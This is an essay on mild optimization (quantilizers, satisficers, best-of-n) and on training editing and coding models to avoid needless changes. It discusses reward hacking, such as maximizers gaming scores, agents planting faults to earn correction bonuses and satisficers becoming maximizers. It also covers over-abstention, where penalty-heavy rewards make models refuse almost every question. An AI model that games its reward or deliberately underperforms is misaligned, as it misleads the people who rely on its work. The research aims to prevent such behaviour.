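A less demanding rule would let the agent carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. The agent could then choose a modest plan, but it could also choose an extreme one with a 0.99999999 chance.

Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer may have reason to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, so it can expect to score at least as well as a satisficer. If a satisficer has any plan that meets its standard, it can therefore meet the standard by becoming a maximizer. This is the simpler solution when the original plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself.

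A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer can reach her standard only by becoming a maximizer before a game starts. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paper clips from a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paper clips or goes on to a second round, where the host offers her 9. If she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximizer, she would refuse it and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

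Other readers objected that a satisficer whose present plan is good enough has no reason to change itself. Sally could also avoid the problem by planning to refuse the first offer, without changing her personality. These objections weaken the claim in Armstrong's title that satisficers *want* to become maximizers, but not the weaker claim that nothing in a satisficer's standard prevents it from becoming one. *Mild optimization* makes this point by calling satisficing consistent but not stable, meaning that a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also approves of others.

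A writing assistant usually can't rewrite itself, but it may be able to delegate the search for a better draft. If a user tells an agent to get a draft to 8 out of 10 from an automatic judge, the agent could write a script that produces a thousand versions and keeps the highest-scoring one. This meets the standard but has all the problems of a hard search.

Simon's satisficer is less exposed to this because it stops at the first acceptable alternative. If the original draft is the first acceptable one, the agent never considers the script. The satisficer in Armstrong's argument can choose any acceptable plan, with no rule favoring modest ones. Much of the restraint in Simon's procedure therefore comes from the order in which it considers alternatives.

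Telling an agent to change as little as possible doesn't make it mild either, because it is still optimizing as hard as it can. *Mild optimization* warns that this can break an impact measure that has even a subtle flaw. An assistant that minimized edit distance this way might prefer a clumsy two-letter fix to a clear five-word one.

### Quantilizers and their bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action that a trusted source, such as a human editor, might take. A quantilizer scores these actions and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

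To revise a draft this way, an assistant would need a large sample of revisions a trusted editor might make, with each appearing as often as the editor would make it. With *q* = 0.1, it would rank them by score, keep the top tenth and return one of those at random. With *q* = 1, it would imitate the editor. As *q* approaches zero, it would return the highest-scoring revision the editor could produce.

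The advantage of this procedure is a limit on harm that the score fails to capture. Write γ(*a*) for the probability of an action *a* under the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of *q*. The quantilizer drops everything else, so it has to multiply the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. An action on the boundary may count only in part. For every action, then,

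*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of each action, which may be zero but is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

Σ *Q*(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ γ(*a*)·*c*(*a*),

and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its trusted source, and one with *q* = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The proof assumes nothing about which actions are harmful or why, so the designer doesn't need to know.

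Suppose one possible revision of the Millbrook summary adds the invented claim that the monitors "will cut absences by a third", and the judge gives this revision the top score. A careful editor would write such a claim once in 1,000 revisions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose this revision once in 100 times, and a maximizer would choose it every time. If the false figure does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 1 unit for the editor, 10 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximizer.

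No rule with the same limit on hidden cost has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. All of the hidden cost might fall on a single action, and nobody knows which one. To keep its expected cost within 1/*q* times that of the base distribution in every such case, an agent can't give any action more than 1/*q* times its probability under that distribution. Within that cap, the agent scores highest by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

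The bound also means that Armstrong's argument that turning into a maximizer can be a good way to satisfice doesn't necessarily apply to quantilizers. If a human editor would almost never write a script to generate a thousand versions, a quantilizer based on that editor would rarely do so either.

### When imitation or maximizing does better

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer to someone picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is fairly safe even though no one has inspected every apple. But it raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also compares the chosen fraction to a knob. Turning the knob seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

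Carey worked out when turning the knob is worthwhile. An action's true value is its visible score plus a hidden part, and the trusted source's average hidden loss is at most *k*. If the hidden part can be bad but never good, a quantilizer's true value is on average at least

(average score of the top fraction *q*) − *k*/*q*.

The table applies this to invented scores for an editor whose revisions average 50 points overall, 80 in the top tenth and 90 in the top hundredth.

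| Fraction *q* | Average score | Guarantee if *k* = 0.1 | Guarantee if *k* = 1 | Guarantee if *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 49.9 | 49 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 79 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 80 | −10 | −410 |

Strict selection works best when the editor is very reliable, and selecting from the top tenth works best when the editor is moderately reliable. If the editor is less reliable than that, the assistant should just imitate the editor. Using a quantilizer therefore still requires knowing how often the trusted editor does harm.

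The guarantees change if the score can also miss large benefits. When hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden losses do, either maximizing or imitating offers a better guarantee than anything in between. In the worst case, all the hidden benefits belong to actions that the quantilizer drops, and the actions it keeps carry the full loss. A maximizer could lose no more than that and would at least get the highest score. When neither hidden benefits nor hidden losses have a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

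Editors' habits plausibly have benefits that the judge's score misses. An experienced editor, for example, may leave an odd phrase alone because such phrases often turn out to be deliberate. If the judge scores smoother wording higher, a quantilizer would discard many of the revisions that keep the phrase and lose much of the benefit of this habit.

Carey also tested quantilizers with values of *q* from 0.01 to 0.5 in three simulated tasks, using demonstrations by human players. In one task, a car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line, but it was scored on how far to the right it was. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could use a known trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers, to collect points indefinitely. Agents trained to maximize the score gamed it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers.

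The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball. Pinball was the only one of the three tasks in which the theoretical guarantee applied. In practice, a quantilizer learns from a limited set of examples and only approximates the distribution it should follow, which may explain the weaker results. All three tasks are also much simpler than revising a text.

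Repeated decisions cause a further problem, which MIRI lists among the known limits. Suppose a notice gives the time of a meeting in its first and last paragraphs. Cutting either mention is harmless, but cutting both leaves parents without the time. If an editor cuts each mention 1 time in 20, independently, both disappear once in 400 revisions. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that treats the paragraphs separately may cut each mention up to half the time, so both could disappear in one revision out of four, 100 times as often as with the editor. If the quantilizer chose a revision of the whole notice at once, both would disappear at most 10 times as often as with the editor, or once in 40 revisions.

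Separate choices are safe in this respect if their harms simply add up, since each choice then stays within its own limit. Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, used such an assumption to extend quantilizers to decisions made over many steps, and showed that a computer can find the right policy about as efficiently as an ordinary optimal one. But when an assistant edits sentence by sentence or over several rounds, the harms often don't simply add up, because the meaning of one sentence depends on the others.

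### Targets and short horizons

Another family of designs gives the agent a target to hit instead of a score to maximize. An aspiration-based agent aims for an expected total equal to a set amount, whereas a satisficer aims for at least that amount and may take far more. Before each step, the aspiration-based agent predicts the lowest and highest totals each action could lead to. It then picks one action that would leave it at or below the target and another that would leave it at or above, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. After seeing the result, it updates the target for the remaining steps.

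Suppose an assistant wants a summary that averages 200 words over many tasks, and it can write either a 180-word version or a 230-word version. It should choose the longer one with a probability of

(200 − 180)/(230 − 180) = 0.4,

since 0.6 · 180 + 0.4 · 230 = 200. If the agent's predictions are correct and the target is within reach at the start, repeating this calculation at every step guarantees that the expected total equals the target.

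Meeting a target on average doesn't by itself make the agent safe. An agent told to return the climate to its earlier average temperature could meet that target on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. Designers therefore add other criteria for choosing actions, such as how much an action changes the world or how unusual it is.

Targets work well for quantities such as length or reading level, where both too much and too little are bad. They work less well for the quality of a text, because nobody wants a worse version when a better one is equally easy to produce. A target for the number of edits would be a mistake, because the assistant would have to make changes even to a finished draft.

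Developers can also limit how far ahead an agent plans. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the agent optimizes only over a short horizon, while an overseer considers later effects when giving approval. This removes the incentive for tricks that bring reward only after several steps. For example, an editing agent rewarded over a whole session might leave an awkward sentence in the first round so that it could be rewarded for fixing it in the second. An agent rewarded for each round separately would have no reason to do this. The method doesn't guarantee good behavior, because an agent with a short horizon can still stumble on a harmful strategy that also looks good in the short term.

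### Counting options and counting costs

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, doubt that milder ways of choosing address the main danger, which they argue comes less from maximizing than from how easily designers can point an agent at different goals. In their example, a video-game character can either die at once or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer survives in four of the six. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 points always survives in two of them and survives half the time in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to live. Both agents tend to survive because survival leaves more outcomes open, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for many ways of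 choosing. In more complex settings, keeping options open can mean gaining power.

Their result covers quantilizers only if the base distribution gives every option the same probability, a condition that Turner's blog post about the paper describes as a uniform prior over plans. A base distribution drawn from human behavior gives most extreme plans very little probability, which is why quantilizers use one. In the same post, Turner still likes the theorems but calls common worries about utility maximization "subtly misguided". The theorems also count possible goals without showing which goals a trained system will have. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such results bear on whether AI may soon threaten humanity.

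The counting argument has a more modest use in editing. Suppose an assistant considers the original text and 99 revisions, each with a different score. Across all possible assignments of those scores to the versions, a maximizer would choose a revision 99% of the time, because 99 of the 100 versions are revisions. A satisficer that picked at random among the passing versions would also favor revisions. Real scores aren't assigned at random, and a good judge would give a finished draft a high one. But an assistant that treats "leave it alone" as one option among a hundred will rarely choose it unless something in the score or the procedure specifically favors it.

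A more practical objection is that limits on optimization reduce performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind judged that applying conservative optimization everywhere is not worthwhile, though it did not rule out more selective forms. The paper recommends measuring the trade-off between safety and performance in conditions as close as possible to real use. Another wiki page, *Quantilization*, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

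That judgment is reasonable for a system looking for a new drug, where the best candidate may be far more valuable than a typical good one. It applies less to finished work, where an assistant loses little by not searching for the best revision. A limit that was strict for drafts that are already good and loose for those with serious faults would avoid much of the loss, but the assistant would first have to tell the two kinds of draft apart.

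### Best-of-*n* and its softer forms

Best-of-*n* sampling, already used with language models, has a bound much like the quantilizer's. It draws *n* outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a given text only if that text is among the *n* samples, and the probability of that is at most *n* times the text's probability in a single sample. So if a hidden harm is measured by a number that is never negative, its expected value is at most *n* times what it would be for a single sample.

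If the model writes the false claim about absences once in 1,000 samples and that claim always gets the top score, best-of-10 returns it about 1% of the time, much like a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

Best-of-4 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 can each make an output at most four times as likely as it would be in a single sample. The quantilizer chooses evenly from the top quarter of revisions, while best-of-4 sometimes returns a mediocre revision because all four samples were poor. As a result, in the earlier example, where the top 5% of revisions are worthless, the average true value is 0.68 for the quantilizer and 0.62 for best-of-4.

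A more important difference is that best-of-*n* starts from the model's own output, which may not deserve much trust. If training has taught the model to over-edit, the results will stay close to that habit when *n* is small.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how many samples are too many. They proved that, for best-of-*n* and a broad class of similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, depending on how the proxy differs from the true reward. They call the last pattern inevitable, but their theorem allows all four. Having at most one turning point makes the best setting easier to find.

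They also tested soft best-of-*n*, which samples *n* outputs but doesn't always return the top one. It returns output *i* with a probability proportional to

e^(*λ*·*r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the output's proxy reward and *λ* sets how much the reward matters. At *λ* = 0 the choice among the samples is random, and as *λ* grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. With three revisions scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and *λ* = 10, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. The small difference between the first two scores may be an error by the judge, so it makes sense that the second still has a fair chance.

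In a controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses from a small model to one prompt and made the proxy wrong about only the highest-scoring ones. When it was wrong about the top 5%, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *λ* got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*, from around 50 samples upward. In a more realistic experiment, they trained small reward models on preference data, some of it with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where the true reward rose and then fell, choosing a suitable *n* or *λ* avoided the fall. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was to ignore the proxy and sample at random.

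Finding the right setting requires true rewards for a set of examples. Khalaf and colleagues took theirs from a larger reward model, which is convenient for an experiment but is still a proxy. For editing, the equivalent would be careful human judgments of a few hundred revisions, including whether each draft needed revising at all. The models in the experiment were also small, with 1.4 billion parameters in the writing model and 44 million in some of the judge models.

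Pessimistic selection protects against a different weakness, the judge's uncertainty. The system can have several judges score each version and rank the versions by their lowest scores. Suppose three judges give the original notice 7, 7 and 7, and a rewrite 10, 9 and 4. The rewrite has the higher average, 7.7, but the pessimistic rule keeps the original. This helps only when the judges disagree, because if all three like the same kind of polish, they will all overrate the rewrite.

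Khalaf and colleagues write that existing remedies for reward hacking, such as combining several reward models, have had varying success and usually need extra computation or estimates. Huang, Block and colleagues proved in 2025 that best-of-*n* suffers from reward hacking when *n* is large. Their remedy uses rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects each candidate with a calculated probability.

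SITAlign, a method from 2025, applies Simon's separate minimum levels to text generation. It still maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, but requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach set thresholds. This prevents the model from falling below a threshold to gain a little more of the main reward.

An editing assistant could reverse the arrangement by setting thresholds for clarity, completeness and accuracy, and maximizing closeness to the original. A draft that passed every threshold would come back unchanged, since no other version could be closer to the original. If a draft failed one, the assistant would look for the nearest version that passed them all. Developers can apply a similar preference during training by penalizing edits. Both approaches depend on a judge that can tell whether a draft passes.

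### Why a limit on optimization does not produce restraint

The bound that limits how often a quantilizer chooses harmful revisions also limits how often it leaves drafts unchanged. The following figures are inferred from the bound, not taken from a published result. Suppose the base source returns 2% of drafts unchanged. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can raise that to 20% at most, even if every draft is finished and the judge always gives the unchanged text the top score. Best-of-10 would reach about 18%. To leave 90% of these drafts unchanged, best-of-*n* would need 114 samples, which could also make a rare, harmful revision of some other draft up to 114 times as likely.

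A better base source helps much more than stronger selection. If the source is a human editor who returns 60% of finished drafts unchanged, *q* = 0.6 is enough for a quantilizer to be able to leave all of them unchanged. Changing the request can also make a model more likely to leave work unchanged, as permission to make no changes did in FixedBench.

A developer could also always include the original among the candidates, whatever the base source would do. The assistant could then return any finished draft unchanged, but the limit of 1/*q* or *n* would no longer apply to that choice. If the judge wrongly preferred the original, the assistant would leave a faulty draft, such as a notice with the wrong date, unchanged every time. Google DeepMind makes a related point that doing nothing is often a safe fallback for an agent, but not for a car heading toward a wall.

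The score has to rank the original draft correctly against the revisions, whether or not the original is one of the candidates. Mild optimization can make extreme edits rarer when the judge is wrong, but it can't determine whether a draft needs editing. If the judge gives higher scores to visible changes, a quantilizer will make ordinary but unnecessary edits.

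## Why models are trained to change things and how restraint can be trained

Training may teach models to make unnecessary changes in at least three ways. Developers may train them almost entirely on tasks that need a change. Human raters, or the reward models that predict their choices, may score replies higher when they are longer or more visibly different from the original. Training may also teach models to accept whatever a request assumes, including that something is wrong. Researchers have tested parts of these explanations, but mostly on small models or by changing the prompt.

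### Tasks that always need a change

Gloaguen and colleagues explain that the tasks in SWE-bench come from real changes to software that turned at least one failing test into a passing one. An agent that submits nothing therefore fails every task. Researchers often filter training data in the same way. When Zhu and colleagues damaged working programs to create repair exercises, they threw out any program that still passed its tests. This filter makes sense for teaching repair, but a model trained only on such exercises never earns a reward for leaving code alone.

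Gloaguen and colleagues think this kind of training probably causes action bias. They did not test the idea, which would require training similar agents on different mixtures of tasks. The closest test comes from grammar correction. Staruch and colleagues found that their model made fewer needless corrections when more of its training sentences were already correct. This supports the general idea, but only for a small model correcting single sentences.

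The evidence about rewards that ignore the size of an edit is stronger. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, used reinforcement learning to train small models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Any correct repair earned a reward, however much code it changed. As training went on, the models fixed more bugs but also made much larger edits. On Verilog, the pass rate of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of its repairs that both passed and were no larger than the known repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

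This reward gives a complete rewrite as much credit as a one-line fix, though it doesn't directly favor large edits. Ke and colleagues suspect that the models learned to make big changes that might happen to produce a correct program, without finding the bug. The experiment shows that such a reward can cause over-editing. It doesn't show that this is why the leading models over-edit, or explain why agents edit code that has no bug.

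### Raters who prefer visible work

The idea that raters encourage needless edits is still mostly conjecture. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, say that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful, but they did not study raters. Raters may well reward a rewrite because it looks like more work, but a rater who has to check every changed line might prefer the original. To find out, researchers could show raters finished drafts, each with two replies, one that approves the draft and one that rewrites it, and train models on the choices.

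Mohamadi and colleagues have better evidence about automatic rewards. Developers often give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". The researchers told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. One would expect this if training had made answering a habit, though the experiment did not compare the same models before and after training.

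It is surprising, then, that one line allowing the coding agents in FixedBench to make no changes had such a large effect. This may be because an agent can run the code and find positive evidence that nothing is wrong, while answering "I don't know" means giving up on a question. If so, success in training one kind of abstention may not carry over to the other.

### Deference to the request

Deference is the best tested of the three explanations, at least as a description of behavior. Gloaguen and colleagues call it "task-level sycophancy", meaning that agents go along with a bug report's claim that a bug exists. When researchers changed what a request assumed or permitted but kept the work the same, the number of needless edits changed too.

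Bui found that after a complaint with no details, Gemini models lowered their confidence in correct work as much as in incorrect work. On difficult exam questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandoned 70.2% of its right answers after mistaken criticism, compared with 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 7.5% for Gemini 4.0 Argon. Deference is therefore not inevitable in a language model. But these models differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison can't show which part of their training made the difference.

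### Four ways to train smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues, who built the over-editing benchmark of small Python functions, also tried to train models to edit less. They put between one and ten faults into each of 4,141 working programs and used these to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They tested the model on the same kinds of fault and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. Testing on new kinds shows whether the model has learned to make small repairs in general or only to undo the kinds of fault it has seen.

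They compared four training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning: the model imitates the known repair.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning: the model writes eight repairs for each program and imitates the three smallest that pass the tests.
- Direct preference optimization: the model writes eight repairs and learns to prefer the smallest passing one to the largest.
- Reinforcement learning: the model writes 16 repairs and receives a score for each, based on whether it passes and how much it changes.

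The table shows the results. Excess edit distance covers only repairs that passed. The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Pass rate, familiar faults | Pass rate, new faults | Mean excess, new faults | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
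| Direct preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to undo familiar faults. The model then repaired fewer than half of the programs with new faults and lost almost half of its general coding score. Its successful edits were tiny, but it failed too often to be of much use. The other three methods had nearly equal pass rates on new faults. Reinforcement learning produced by far the smallest edits of those three and was the only method that did not reduce general coding skill.

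In a second comparison, every program had exactly one fault. The untrained model passed 74.5% of the tasks with a mean excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it passed 75.3% with an excess of 0.024, so the training mainly reduced how much the model edited. Preference optimization reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but the pass rate dropped to 64.0%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that making smaller edits is more like a preference than a new skill. They got almost the same result by training only a small set of added weights and leaving the original model fixed. The model could presumably already make small repairs, which would also explain why asking for them works fairly well.

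### The reward and its break-even point

For a repair that passes the tests, the reward in these experiments is

*r* = 0.1 − *E*,

where *E* is the excess edit distance. A repair that fails scores −0.2. The two are equal when 0.1 − *E* = −0.2, which gives *E* = 0.3. A working repair with an excess of 0.3 therefore scores the same as a failure, and a larger one scores worse. The earlier example of a one-token fix with 60 needless tokens had an excess of about 0.37. Its reward would be −0.27, so the model would have scored higher by not fixing the bug.

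An attempt with excess *E* and a chance *p* of passing earns, on average, *p*·(0.3 − *E*) more reward than a failure. For a small repair with an excess of 0.05 and a 20% chance of passing, that is 0.050. For a broad rewrite with an excess of 0.25 and a 90% chance, it is 0.045. The small repair has the higher expected reward, but most people with a broken program would choose the rewrite.

That did little harm here because every planted fault had a small repair. The full reward led to a higher pass rate than a reward for correctness alone (78.2% compared with 73.5%), with about a quarter as much excess change. It wouldn't automatically penalize a large change that a real bug needs, since the excess is measured from the known repair. But if the model can find only a roundabout solution, it may learn to give up under this reward.

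Zhu and colleagues also tested the trained models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, using only bugs confined to a single method. The mean excess of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. The preference for small edits carried over to a new language and to bugs that were not planted. Because the pass rates were so low, the averages are based on few successful repairs.

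### A gentler edit penalty

Ke and colleagues designed a reward under which a correct repair always beats a failed one. A failed repair scores 0, and a correct one scores

1 − *β*·*P*,

where *P* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for repairs that are large compared with the model's other correct repairs of the same program. In their best setting, *β* is 0.05, so no correct repair scores below 0.95. The training compares attempts at the same program with one another, so even this small penalty matters once most of them are correct. The penalty applies only to programs that the model repairs in at least 80% of its attempts, which lets it concentrate on correctness when a bug is hard.

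With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model passed 68.7% of the Verilog tasks, about the same as with the correctness-only reward. But the share of repairs that passed and were no larger than the known repair was 68.1%, compared with 8.5% for the correctness-only reward. On Python, that share rose from 60.7% before training to 81.6% after.

In one Python task, a function was supposed to round halves away from zero but rounded them toward zero. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function and mishandled negative halves. The model trained with the edit penalty changed only the two faulty lines.

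The 80% threshold may matter less than the size of the penalty. Applying the same small penalty to every correct repair gave almost identical results on Python, while raising *β* to 0.25 reduced the pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8%.

### Training models to correct themselves

An earlier project at Google DeepMind shows how training against harmful changes can go too far. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems and then review each answer. They told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Before self-correction training, the model turned far more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

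The researchers tried two kinds of imitation training, one on the model's own successful corrections and one on wrong answers paired with right ones. They also repeated each with added examples in which a right answer stays right. The last row of the table shows SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method. The last two columns show shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
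|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Own corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Own corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Adding the examples of right answers nearly eliminated the harm from training on the model's own corrections, but also halved the useful corrections. With the paired answers, the same addition stopped the model from spoiling any right answers, but also from correcting any wrong ones. A developer who looked only at the last column would consider this result perfect and miss the lost corrections.

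Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. On the training problems, a model can score equally well by learning to correct its mistakes or by giving the best first answer it can and never changing it. The models drifted toward never changing it. SCoRe counters this in two stages. It first rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the untrained model, so the model has mistakes to practice on. It then rewards both answers and adds a bonus of

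*α*·(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is positive if the model corrects a mistake and negative if it spoils a right answer.

A bonus for improvement can also reward a bad first attempt. Two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + *α*. Kumar and colleagues recommend an *α* above 1, so under this scoring alone the model would score higher by deliberately making a mistake and then fixing it. That apparently did not happen, since the first answers became more accurate. But an editing assistant trained on a similar bonus could learn to leave faults in its first draft.

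The method may not suit small models. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the constraint on first answers caused training to collapse, with rewards falling to zero. It suggests this happened because a small model's second answer is so similar to its first that constraining the first also constrains the second.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − *λ*·(1 − *p*) on average, so it should answer only if

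*p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

With *λ* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with *λ* = 10 it is about 91%.

On logic puzzles, a small model trained with *λ* = 0 got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With *λ* = 1, its errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With *λ* = 20, it abstained on everything. With *λ* = 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, and stopping then would have left a model that abstained on almost every question. By step 300, its abstention rate on the easy puzzles had fallen to 10%.

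The trade-off was less favorable on competition mathematics, where raising *λ* from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstention could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

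In this scheme, "I don't know" earns 0 whatever the right answer is. But "No change needed" is a claim about the draft that can be false, so its reward has to depend on whether the draft needs changes. Otherwise, a model could earn as much for approving a notice with the wrong date as for approving a finished one.

### A separate model that decides whether to try

Developers can also leave the repair agent unchanged and have another model decide when to use it. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google on 174 employee-reported bugs. A model read each report and estimated whether the agent was likely to fix the bug. It was given guidelines rather than trained, and considered, for example, whether the report described a clear problem and pointed to a precise place in the code.

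The agent's attempts succeeded 11.3% of the time across all the bugs. When it attempted only the 39 bugs that the model rated as promising, the success rate was about 21%. Adding a second check that kept only the highest-rated finished patches raised the rate to 53% but left patches for only 12 bugs.

This reduces the number of bad patches that programmers have to review, but it doesn't address action bias. Cambronero and colleagues assume that every bug needs a code change, and their first model predicts whether the agent will succeed. It reads only the report, not the code, so it can't detect that someone has already fixed the bug. A clear, detailed report of a bug that has already been fixed would probably pass.

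### Small edits are not the same as no edits

The edit penalties train a model to make small changes to broken code. Every program in the training data had a fault, so the data included no cases where the right response was to change nothing. A model that always changed one token could do very well on such data and still edit every finished program it received.

Adding sound programs to the training data of Zhu and colleagues would be a start, but their reward would barely favor leaving those programs unchanged. A sound program needs no changes, so returning it untouched earns the full 0.1. A needless one-token edit to a 100-token program still earns 0.09 if the tests pass, while failing to fix a one-token bug loses 0.3. If the model could identify the right fix for a possible one-token bug, making that edit would therefore raise its average reward whenever the chance of a bug was above about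 3%. To train abstention, the reward would also need a fixed penalty for any change to sound code.

The closest thing to such training for coding agents teaches them when to stop. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found that agents often keep working after their own tests pass. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own earlier runs, using 215 examples of stopping and 896 of continuing. The stopping examples came from the point where the agent's tests had passed twice with no change to the patch in between. Stopping there is close to satisficing in Simon's sense, with the repeated pass as the aspiration level.

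Averaged over six training runs, the trained agents cost 30% less to run on 256 new tasks and solved 1.2 percentage points fewer of them. Individual runs ranged from 3.1 points worse to 1.2 points better, so the savings are much more certain than the effect on quality. By comparison, telling the untrained agent to submit once its tests passed saved only 8.4%. When asked after its first passing test whether to submit, it answered yes only 6 to 7% of the time, although its patch was already correct in most of the cases where it continued.

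The agent learned to stop at the right time only when the examples tied stopping to evidence it could see. When Yang and colleagues put the stopping points at random places in the runs, the agent learned to give up and solved just 2.2% of the tasks. Placing them at plausible times, but not after a passing test, lowered its score by 14.6 points. Even a passing test could mislead, since about 30% of the runs that passed the agent's tests failed the hidden ones.

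These agents learned when to stop working on a patch they had already written. Direct evidence on including training examples that need no change comes from grammar correction, and SCoRe's results on correct answers are a close parallel. No published experiment seems to train a coding agent on a mixture of broken and already repaired programs and then test it on both.

### What no-change training data needs

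The most useful training examples would come in matched sets. Gloaguen and colleagues paired the same bug report with unrepaired code, correctly repaired code and code with a failed repair. They used these sets only for testing, but their method works on any collection of similar tasks, so developers could use it to make training data. Since the report stays the same, the model has to examine the code to decide correctly whether to change it. Without the failed repairs, it could learn that any recent attempt at a fix means the bug is gone.

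Matched sets are possible for prose too. One version of the Millbrook summary could include the unsupported claim about absences and another could leave it out, with both accompanied by the same request to "improve this". The requests should vary across sets, and most should not mention that making no changes is allowed. Otherwise the model may learn to hold back only when it has explicit permission.

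Someone also has to check that the examples labeled as sound have no faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the SWE-Gym training tasks, examined 300 patches that had passed their tests during training. It classified 29% as wrong and left another 39% undetermined. If developers used such patches as examples of finished code, they would train models to approve bugs. For prose, which has no tests, several editors could judge each draft independently, and developers could keep only the drafts on which the editors agree.

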